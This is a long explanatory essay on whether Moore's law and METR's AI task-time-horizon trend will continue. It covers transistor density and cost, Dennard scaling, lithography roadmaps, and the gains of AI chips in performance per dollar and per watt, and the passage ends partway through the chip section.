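# Will Moore's law and METR's time-horizon trend continue, and what would a stall mean for AI progress?

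## What the trends measure and what it means for one to stall

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per component, doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years a decade later. The much newer time-horizon trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. On METR's chart, that length doubles every few months.

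AI forecasts rely heavily on trends like these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the method as recording trends in computing power, algorithms and test results, and then extending them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to Moore's law. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built a model on METR's trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used time horizons to estimate how much more progress is needed to reach an "Automated Coder", meaning an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing its human software engineers. They also admit that the method has "huge weaknesses", the first being that nobody knows what time horizon such a system needs, or whether any finite one would be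 enough.

A lot therefore depends on whether these trends continue. But several other quantities lie between a transistor and a finished task, and each grows at its own rate, so the familiar argument that AI must slow down because Moore's law is ending skips several steps.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A doubling time of *d* months gives a yearly multiple of 2 to the power 12/*d*, and small changes in *d* compound quickly:

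| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 6.6 years |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 380 times | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100,000 times | 1 year |

The usual doubling time for Moore's law is 24 months, and METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons is seven months. The last row is close to the pace since 2024, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, puts at about 3.5 months per doubling. Even rounding affects the yearly multiple. METR (2026) reported a long-run fit of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months, but 196 days is closer to six and a half months and gives a yearly multiple of 3.6.

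A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line's slope is the growth rate and its height is the level, and an error in one need not affect the other. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the seven-month pace.

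Whether a trend looks like a straight line also depends partly on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is a straight line on an ordinary axis, over a period in which the same models' time horizons were multiplying. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a true interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. If he is right, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes too far when it says that a seven-month doubling makes systems "over three times more capable each year". The doubling means that each year's systems succeed at tasks about three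 times as long as the previous year's.

### How models are made and what the computing is for

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have it predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to reduce its errors. Pretraining loss measures how badly it still predicts. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts problems many times, and training reinforces whatever led to successful outputs, such as code that passes its tests. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR researcher Joel Becker suggests informally in *Straight lines on graphs* that pretraining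 "lifts all boats", while later training adds progress on the particular kinds of problem that companies choose to pay for. Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024.

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. Software called a scaffold gives the model a goal and tools, carries out the commands it issues, and returns the results so it can choose its next step. METR's time horizons describe these agents, but not how long they run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

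Developers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total used to train one model. R&D compute also includes the experiments that lead up to that model, many of them unsuccessful. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it runs. It is no longer minor, because developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model think for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread. Developers have to divide the same supply of chips among all these uses.

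### From transistors to measured ability

More transistors generally make a faster chip. Designers also gain speed from larger chips, faster memory, circuits specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and less precise number formats, without needing denser transistors. Chip performance can therefore keep rising for a while after growth in transistor counts slows.

Performance per dollar also depends on what a factory charges for a processed wafer, what memory costs, and how much profit the chip's seller takes. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst looking at the trend in the summer of 2024 could easily have concluded that it had stalled.

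The total amount of computation bought depends on budgets as well as chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and better value per dollar accounts for less than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from spending, which has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year to make up the difference. Growth also depends on electricity and construction, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. An investment slump would slow this trend even if chips kept improving at the same rate.

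Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train a single model has grown five times a year since 2020, through more chips in parallel, longer training runs, and better chips. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. If budgets kept growing at that rate, training compute would grow about as fast even if price-performance stopped improving. Chip supply may be a more pressing limit. Training compute has lately grown faster than the supply of new chips, and that can continue only while the largest runs take a larger share of the chips or get longer. Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that holding utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters more parallel takes constant software engineering, which outsiders see only as growth in compute.

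Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques, which let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on the image-recognition test ImageNet halved roughly every nine months.

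Better algorithms may not make up for a hardware slowdown, because researchers need computers to find and test them, and some ideas only help at large scale. Epoch AI tentatively leans towards the view that hardware drives algorithmic progress too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model that assumes all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on compute, and derive from it that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute. Becker himself calls that assumption "perhaps overly aggressive". How much a break in the hardware trend would slow the growth of time horizons depends largely on how far that assumption holds.

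The step from effective compute to measured ability is the least understood. It depends on which problems the developers used for reinforcement learning, on inference compute, on the scaffold, and on the test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that gap equals two and a half years of progress. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* points out that nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do at a given perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, even though perplexity itself is easy to extrapolate.

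### Four events that people call a stall

These cases can look much the same on a chart. Strictly, a stall is a lasting fall in the growth rate of the quantity being measured, so only a slower exponential and a flat line count.

Growth in AI chip supply has already slowed, though it is still exponential. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so their doubling time rose from under five months to nine. Over three years, the new rate would multiply quarterly additions by about 16, compared with 216 at the old rate. Growth of 2.5 times a year is still very fast by the standards of almost any other industry.

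A trend can stop altogether when the next step costs more than anyone will pay. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Ramjets had reached their limit, and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

A test can also saturate, meaning that its tasks are too easy to tell better models apart, so scores flatten or lose their meaning. METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, but its estimates were already imprecise below that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two years of progress at the seven-month doubling pace would fit inside that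 interval. In response, METR developed a harder set of evaluations, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented in November. Its tasks take people far longer.

A trend can also end because progress moves to something it doesn't measure. Propeller aircraft stopped setting speed records when jets arrived, but aircraft kept getting faster. Reasoning models may have caused a similar shift in AI. Epoch AI reports that the ECI has risen 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a chart of only non-reasoning models would miss most of the progress. Forecasters also change what they measure. Lifland and colleagues, for example, now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

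### When a straight line is evidence

A close fit shows only that past points lie near a line. METR's original regression had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) cites this figure but disputes METR's conclusion. The early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, would fit about as well, because a sigmoid begins as an exponential and flattens only as it nears a ceiling. METR declines to fit one because it has seen no slowing, and because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. Those are fair reasons not to predict a ceiling, but one may still exist.

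Every exponential eventually flattens, but Astral Codex Ten argues that this doesn't help predict when. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and the rates kept falling. Official forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, and it kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted flattening curves to METR's data, and the next model exceeded their forecast.

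Forecasts are much more reliable when we know what drives a trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when cases will peak, and an engineer could have calculated the maximum speed of ramjets in advance. AI forecasters understand only part of what drives progress. They know what data centres cost and how long they take to build, but it is still unclear why more compute makes models more capable and whether it will continue to.

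For a process nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten falls back on Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its version, a trend of age *T* has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives *T* = 7, a median of seven more years, and a 22% chance of a break within two. The starting date is the weak point, because the essay's own rule counts from the last change of shape, and time horizons appear to have sped up in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a median of only two or three more years, though the next change could as easily be another speed-up.

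The other good reason to trust a trend is that it has continued for a long time through changes in the mechanism behind it. Moore's law lasted for decades while manufacturers repeatedly changed how they built transistors, which suggests that it depended on something more durable than any one technique. METR's record covers seven years and one large change of method, the introduction of reasoning models, and the slope seems to have changed at about the same time.

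That makes "the trend continues" an ambiguous forecast. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her own median to 24 hours in case the faster pace held. By early March the estimate for the leading model was already about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. His early forecasts had often assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. This record is a good reason not to depart from a trend on a hunch, but it gives less support for any particular slope, and less still for extrapolating one far ahead. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*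 advises against extending the trends much beyond tasks of one working month, because by then AI will probably be speeding up AI research, and because growth in compute may slow around 2030.

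## Moore's law: transistor density and the cost of a transistor

People use the name "Moore's law" for several different claims, and whether the law is dead depends mostly on which of them they mean.

### What Moore predicted

Moore was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). In it he worked out how many components, such as transistors and resistors, to put on one circuit to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But it also raises the chance of a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole circuit. Past a certain number of components, the losses from ruined circuits exceed the savings.

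The chip size with the lowest cost per component was about ten components in 1962, as Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*, and about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year. Moore extended this trend for another decade, to 65,000 components in 1975, and expected the cost of each component to fall by 90% in the first five years. He based the trend on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

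Moore's law was never about the largest number of components that could fit on a chip, or about getting twice as many transistors for twice the money.

By 1975 Moore was at Intel and his prediction had held up. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. Chips had grown about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "cleverness", mostly better layouts that wasted less space. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years, and Moore suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

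Moore was able to forecast that stall correctly because he knew what was driving the trend and which part was running out. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* finds that transistor counts then doubled every two years for decades.

### Transistor count, density and cost

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. That is an average of one doubling every two years for 53 years, in line with Moore's law. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Its predecessor, the H100 of 2022, had 80 billion transistors on a single die. In those two years, the number of transistors grew by a factor of 2.6 per package but only 1.3 per die.

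Density, the number of transistors in a given area, shows the slowdown more clearly. For decades each new manufacturing process, or node, shrank the lines on a chip by 30%. A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up about half the area, so density doubled. James, in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, adds that this cut the cost of a transistor by 20–30% a year. The recent processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, have gained much less:

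| TSMC process | Start of production | Density compared with the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| N5 ("5 nm") | 2020 | 1.8 times, logic only |
| N3E ("3 nm") | 2023 | 1.6 times for logic, about 1.3 times for a typical chip |
| N2 ("2 nm") | 2025 | 1.15 to 1.23 times |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028, planned | about 1.2 times, logic only |

A typical chip on N2 is therefore 50–60% denser than one on N5, which came out five and a half years earlier. At that pace, density doubles every eight to ten years. TSMC also sells refinements between generations, which add even less. TSMC (2026) announced that N2U, due in 2028, will be 2–3% denser than an earlier version of its 2 nm process, and that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than A14.

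The names of these processes are misleading. Nothing on a "2 nm" chip is spaced 2 nanometres apart, and a smaller number in the name is a poor guide to how much denser the chip is. In the industry's roadmap for "5 nm" chips, cited in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, neighbouring transistor gates were 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires were 36 nanometres apart.

### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

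For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and the extra speed produced no extra heat per unit of area. Moore had pointed this out in 1965. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well:

- The transistor takes up about half the area.
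- Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7.
- The energy it uses each time it switches depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 cubed, or about 0.34.
- It can switch about 1.4 times as often.
- Its power is energy per switch times switches per second, or 0.34 times 1.4, which is about half.

Transistors that use half the power in half the area give off as much heat per square millimetre as before. Designers got twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and could cool the chip in the same way. The 18-month version of Moore's law also comes from these gains in number and speed. Moore never said 18 months himself and credited the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague, who combined the two-year doubling in transistors with their rising speed to predict computer performance.

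The rule failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and to switch quickly it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the transistor therefore means lowering the threshold too. But some current leaks through even when the gate voltage is below the threshold, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that the threshold falls. SemiAnalysis describes how chip designers still make this trade-off, using low-threshold transistors for speed and high-threshold ones to save power. The insulation under the gate had also thinned to a few atoms, so electrons were tunnelling through it.

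By the mid-2000s, supply voltages had levelled off at around one volt. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. A transistor that switches 1.4 times as often then uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Chips were already close to the limit of practical cooling, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, and Nvidia's AI chips today run at about 2 GHz.

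Transistor counts kept rising anyway. Designers used the extra transistors to add parallel processing units, which were hard for much ordinary software to use but suit neural networks very well.

### Why shrinking got harder

Leakage also limits how small a transistor can be, because the gate has less control over the current as the channel between the transistor's two ends gets shorter. The spacing between gates can't shrink much further either, since each transistor needs room for its gate, insulation and electrical contacts. The Belgian research institute imec expects this spacing to reach its practical limit after about 2030, according to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). Later gains would have to come from shorter rows of transistors and from stacking.

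Memory has limited density gains even more. Processors keep the data they need most in SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors to store one bit. Designers already pack these cells about as tightly as the process allows, and small random differences between transistors make smaller cells unreliable. The SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E is the same size as the one in N5, at 0.021 square micrometres. If a chip is half logic and half SRAM by area, and the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while the memory doesn't shrink, the whole chip becomes only 1.23 times as dense.

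Manufacturers print circuits with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines can resolve features of about 13 nanometres in one exposure. To print finer features, a factory must build up one layer from several exposures, which takes longer and makes misalignment more likely.

### New transistors, stacked chips and High-NA

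Engineers have dealt with leakage by wrapping the gate further around the channel. Older transistors had a gate only on top. In the FinFET, the channel became a raised fin with the gate on three sides, and in the newest "gate-all-around" transistors, the gate surrounds the channel. TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A both use this newest design. Backside power, which Intel already sells and TSMC is introducing, moves the power wires underneath the transistors, leaving more room above for signal wires.

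The next step is to stack one transistor on top of another. imec expects this at A7, the generation after A10 (*Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*). Its roadmap runs to A3 in 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Chipmakers pay imec to develop these processes, so its roadmap is better evidence of what the industry is working on than of what will arrive on time.

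Manufacturers can also put more dies in a package. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has two large computing dies and eight stacks of memory, according to a Reuters report on SemiWiki. TSMC plans to fit about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks into one package by 2028. Moore anticipated this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller, separately packaged parts. Putting more dies in a package can keep the transistor count rising for years, and it shortens the distance data has to travel. But it doesn't make each transistor cheaper, because ten dies cost about ten times as much to make as one, plus the packaging.

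The main new printing technology is High-NA EUV, from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 improves the resolution of a single exposure from 13 to 8 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. In principle, that allows about 2.6 times as many features in the same area.

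The obstacle is cost. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) puts the price of each High-NA machine at around $400 million, roughly double that of a standard EUV machine. TrendForce's *TSMC Reported to Skip High-NA EUV for A14, Giving Intel an Advantage* (2025) reported that High-NA could raise production costs by up to 2.5 times. If that figure applies to a single exposure, High-NA clearly saves money only on layers that would otherwise need three or more exposures. ASML argues that High-NA also removes several costly steps between exposures, which would lower the break-even point.

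High-NA machines also print a smaller area at a time. They can't print the largest AI chips in one piece, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. Manufacturers can stitch two exposures together or wait for larger masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

TSMC said it would not use High-NA for A14 or A13. It had reason to get more out of its existing machines, since it owned 56% of the world's EUV systems in 2023. Intel, which is trying to win customers back from TSMC, adopted High-NA first. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was shipping processors with some layers printed on High-NA machines. Intel can also print those layers on its older machines, so the shipments show that High-NA works in a factory but not yet that it makes chips denser or cheaper. In September,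 ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, with larger masks ready for production by 2033. TSMC probably would not plan this if it expected transistors to stop shrinking around 2030.

### Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

The cost of a transistor is the price of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Suppose a new process makes a wafer 30% more expensive. If density doubles, each transistor costs 1.3/2 = 0.65 times as much as before, a fall of 35%. If density rises by only 15%, each transistor costs 1.3/1.15 = 1.13 times as much, a rise of 13%. If yield, the share of chips that work, also drops from 80% to 70%, the rise becomes 29%.

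The strongest claim that Moore's law is over is based on cost. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of wafer is now rising faster than transistor density. Hutcheson, of the chip analysis firm TechInsights, had championed the law for more than 40 years. He says Moore believed in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%.

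Hutcheson's supporting argument about inflation in *Moore's Law broken?* is weaker than it looks. He points out that 4% annual inflation adds up to 8.2% over two years, so transistors must get more expensive if density grows only 7% in that time. But the increase is about 1%, all of it due to inflation. Relative to other prices, the transistor would become about 6.5% cheaper. The case for rising transistor costs rests instead on the growing complexity of manufacturing, which raises costs faster than general inflation does.

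Estimates for the newest processes do show a larger rise in cost per transistor. The website Live in the Future estimates that a TSMC 2 nm wafer costs $30,000, 50% more than a 3 nm wafer, while density increases by only 15–23%. That makes each transistor 22–30% more expensive. The consultancy Simon-Kucher gives about the same wafer price and also concludes that shrinking no longer makes transistors cheaper.

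Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16, three generations later. That averages 27% more per generation, in line with the estimate from wafer prices. The two estimates aren't fully independent because Bajarin's model also depends on assumptions about wafer prices. He doesn't publish the model, and he says the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact costs. He also sells a full report with stock recommendations, and the claim that suppliers of scarce chips can charge more is useful to that audience.

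The analysts also disagree on when the trend in transistor cost reversed. Live in the Future dates the reversal to the 28 nm generation, in about 2011. Bajarin says costs were roughly flat for years and began rising only after N3E.

Some of the price increase may be profit rather than cost. Simon-Kucher counts only three manufacturers left at the leading edge, down from a dozen in 2000, and TSMC can't meet demand. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer in 2027. That is about what TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer, if the 50% figure is right. With the same density gain and similar yields, transistors would then be 13–19% cheaper than at 3 nm, and the reversal would disappear. But Rapidus is a government-backed newcomer that has to win customers, so it may well price its wafers below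 cost.

Manufacturers say little about what a transistor costs. TSMC's April announcement of its new processes gave figures for density, speed and power but none for cost per transistor. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which refers to the cost of a chip rather than of a single transistor. The most telling industry statement may be imec's *Is Moore's law dead?*, which accepts that smaller transistors are no longer always cheaper, even though imec depends on chipmakers continuing to pay for them.

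Buyers of leading-edge chips are most likely paying more per transistor than they did one process generation ago. It is much less certain that the cost of making a transistor has risen as much, and a serious competitor to TSMC could bring the price back down.

### Earlier reports of the law's death

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law since at least the 1990s. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end "is always 10 years away". Most of these predictions were based on physical barriers, such as the limits of a particular kind of light, and engineers kept finding ways past them.

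Moore worried more about money. In 1995 he pointed out that if the chip industry kept growing at the same rate, it would make up 10% of the world economy by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. Growth had to slow, while the cost of factories kept rising. Growth did slow, but transistor counts kept rising. The Chip Letter estimates that the industry's revenue was about 0.25% of world output in 2023.

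In the best-known recent argument over Moore's law, in September 2022, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared the law dead and Intel's Pat Gelsinger called it "alive and well". Both had a commercial interest in their position. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so expensive transistors help it justify higher prices and emphasize the value of good design. Intel was asking customers and governments to pay for new factories. By around the end of 2023, Gelsinger was saying that the doubling had slowed to roughly every three years, which brought him closer to Huang's position. Doubling every three years gives about a tenfold increase in a decade, compared with a 32-fold increase from doubling every two years.

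Many predictions of when transistors will stop shrinking have failed, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who names a year. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Hutcheson and Bajarin, because they describe prices and densities that already exist or that manufacturers have announced. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* noted that even imec, which insists that the law is alive, leaves this part out.

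As costs rise, further progress depends on customers who will pay more. Bajarin estimates that the equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and $28–30 billion for N2 and A16. He thinks that without AI, these costs would have drastically slowed progress at the leading edge. If so, a slump in AI investment would reduce chip sales and also take away much of the money for making transistors smaller.

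The effect on AI chips would take time to show, since most of their gains come from sources other than manufacturing. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a factor of only 2.5 in a more than thousandfold improvement over ten years to better manufacturing processes, and most of the rest to chip design and simpler number formats.

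## Performance per dollar and per watt of AI chips

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor density, but some of the steps behind that improvement work only once.

### Where ten years of gains came from

Nvidia's main line of data-centre chips shows how much each step contributed. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) introduced the P100, which had no circuits specialized for neural networks. Five generations later, Nvidia is shipping Rubin.

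| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Computing dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 21 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | – | 2,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed | – | – | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.73 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
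| Bandwidth of links to nearby chips (TB per second) | 0.16 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 700 W | 1,200 W | about 2,300 W |

The speeds are theoretical peaks without sparsity, a feature that can double the advertised speed by skipping zeros, but only if the model has zeros in the right places. Rubin's power draw is the least certain figure. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives a range of 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The top of that range is consistent with a SemiAnalysis estimate, reported in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), that Rubin does 83% more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Blackwell, the B200's generation.

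Rubin's 4-bit speed is about 1,650 times the P100's 16-bit speed. That gain is the product of three factors:

- Rubin has 22 times as many transistors. Its two dies are each close to the largest that a standard machine can print, which gives it about 2.7 times the P100's area. Higher density accounts for the remaining factor of about eight.
- Each transistor contributes 8.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, mainly because of matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Faster clocks also helped.
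- Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes Rubin 8.75 times as fast.

Power use rose nearly eightfold, so the gain per watt is much smaller: about 215-fold with the shorter numbers and 25-fold without them.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divides the credit differently. He breaks down a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years into factors of 32 from number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 3 from manufacturing, 2 from sparsity and 2 from larger dies. Nvidia's transistor counts rose about 29-fold over the same period, so a factor of 3 for manufacturing looks low. This is mostly because Dally credits the speed of matrix units to design, even though they take a lot of transistors. Without the extra transistors, designers would have had much less room for matrix units, so a stall in density would also slow some of the gains he credits to design.

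### The trends per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The fit covers only 12 quarters, from 2023 to 2025, and one major change of chip generation, so the interval may understate how uncertain the next few years are. Growth also averages 49% a year over the longer period from the P100 to the GB300, a 2025 upgrade of the B200 that delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a longer doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% growth a year.

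Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would make a one-time jump without any improvement in the chips.

Epoch AI's estimates of how long AI chips take to double in energy efficiency range from about two to three years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling about every two years at 16-bit precision. A newer overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. An earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, put the doubling time at 3.0 years for chips used in machine learning.

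All of these rates depend on how the analyst treats number formats. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This removes most of the effect of shorter formats. The GB300 has the same number of transistors and the same 8-bit speed as the original Blackwell chip, and only its 4-bit speed is higher, by 50%. Yet it still scores about a third higher per dollar on Epoch AI's measure, and the GB300 accounted for more than half of the tracked spending at the end of 2025.

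Performance grows more slowly when the number format is held fixed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with matrix units and shorter formats adding to that. At that rate, speed grows 22-fold in ten years, which is also how much the transistor count grew from the P100 to Rubin. Without matrix units and shorter formats, then, AI chips would have improved about as fast as their transistor counts, which grew partly because the chips got larger.

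Performance per watt at 16 bits has almost stopped improving. It rose 20-fold from the P100 to the H100 in six years, but only about 20% from the H100 to Rubin in the next four. The slowdown is partly deliberate, since developers now do much of their work at 8 bits and Nvidia has given more of each chip to the shorter formats. At 8 bits, performance per watt rose about 2.7-fold over the same four years, or 28% a year.

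### Which gains can continue

Matrix units were a one-time gain in energy efficiency. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that on an older manufacturing process this overhead took about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much energy as a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction does far more arithmetic for about the same overhead, so the overhead falls to 16–22% of the energy spent on arithmetic. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy.

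Shorter numbers save energy because they need smaller multipliers and less data traffic. As a rule of thumb, halving the length doubles the speed. But a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding to 4 bits is very coarse. Nvidia's 4-bit format compensates by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale. The scale adds half a bit per number, so 8-bit numbers take up about 1.8 times as much memory as this format, rather than twice as much. Nvidia reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result.

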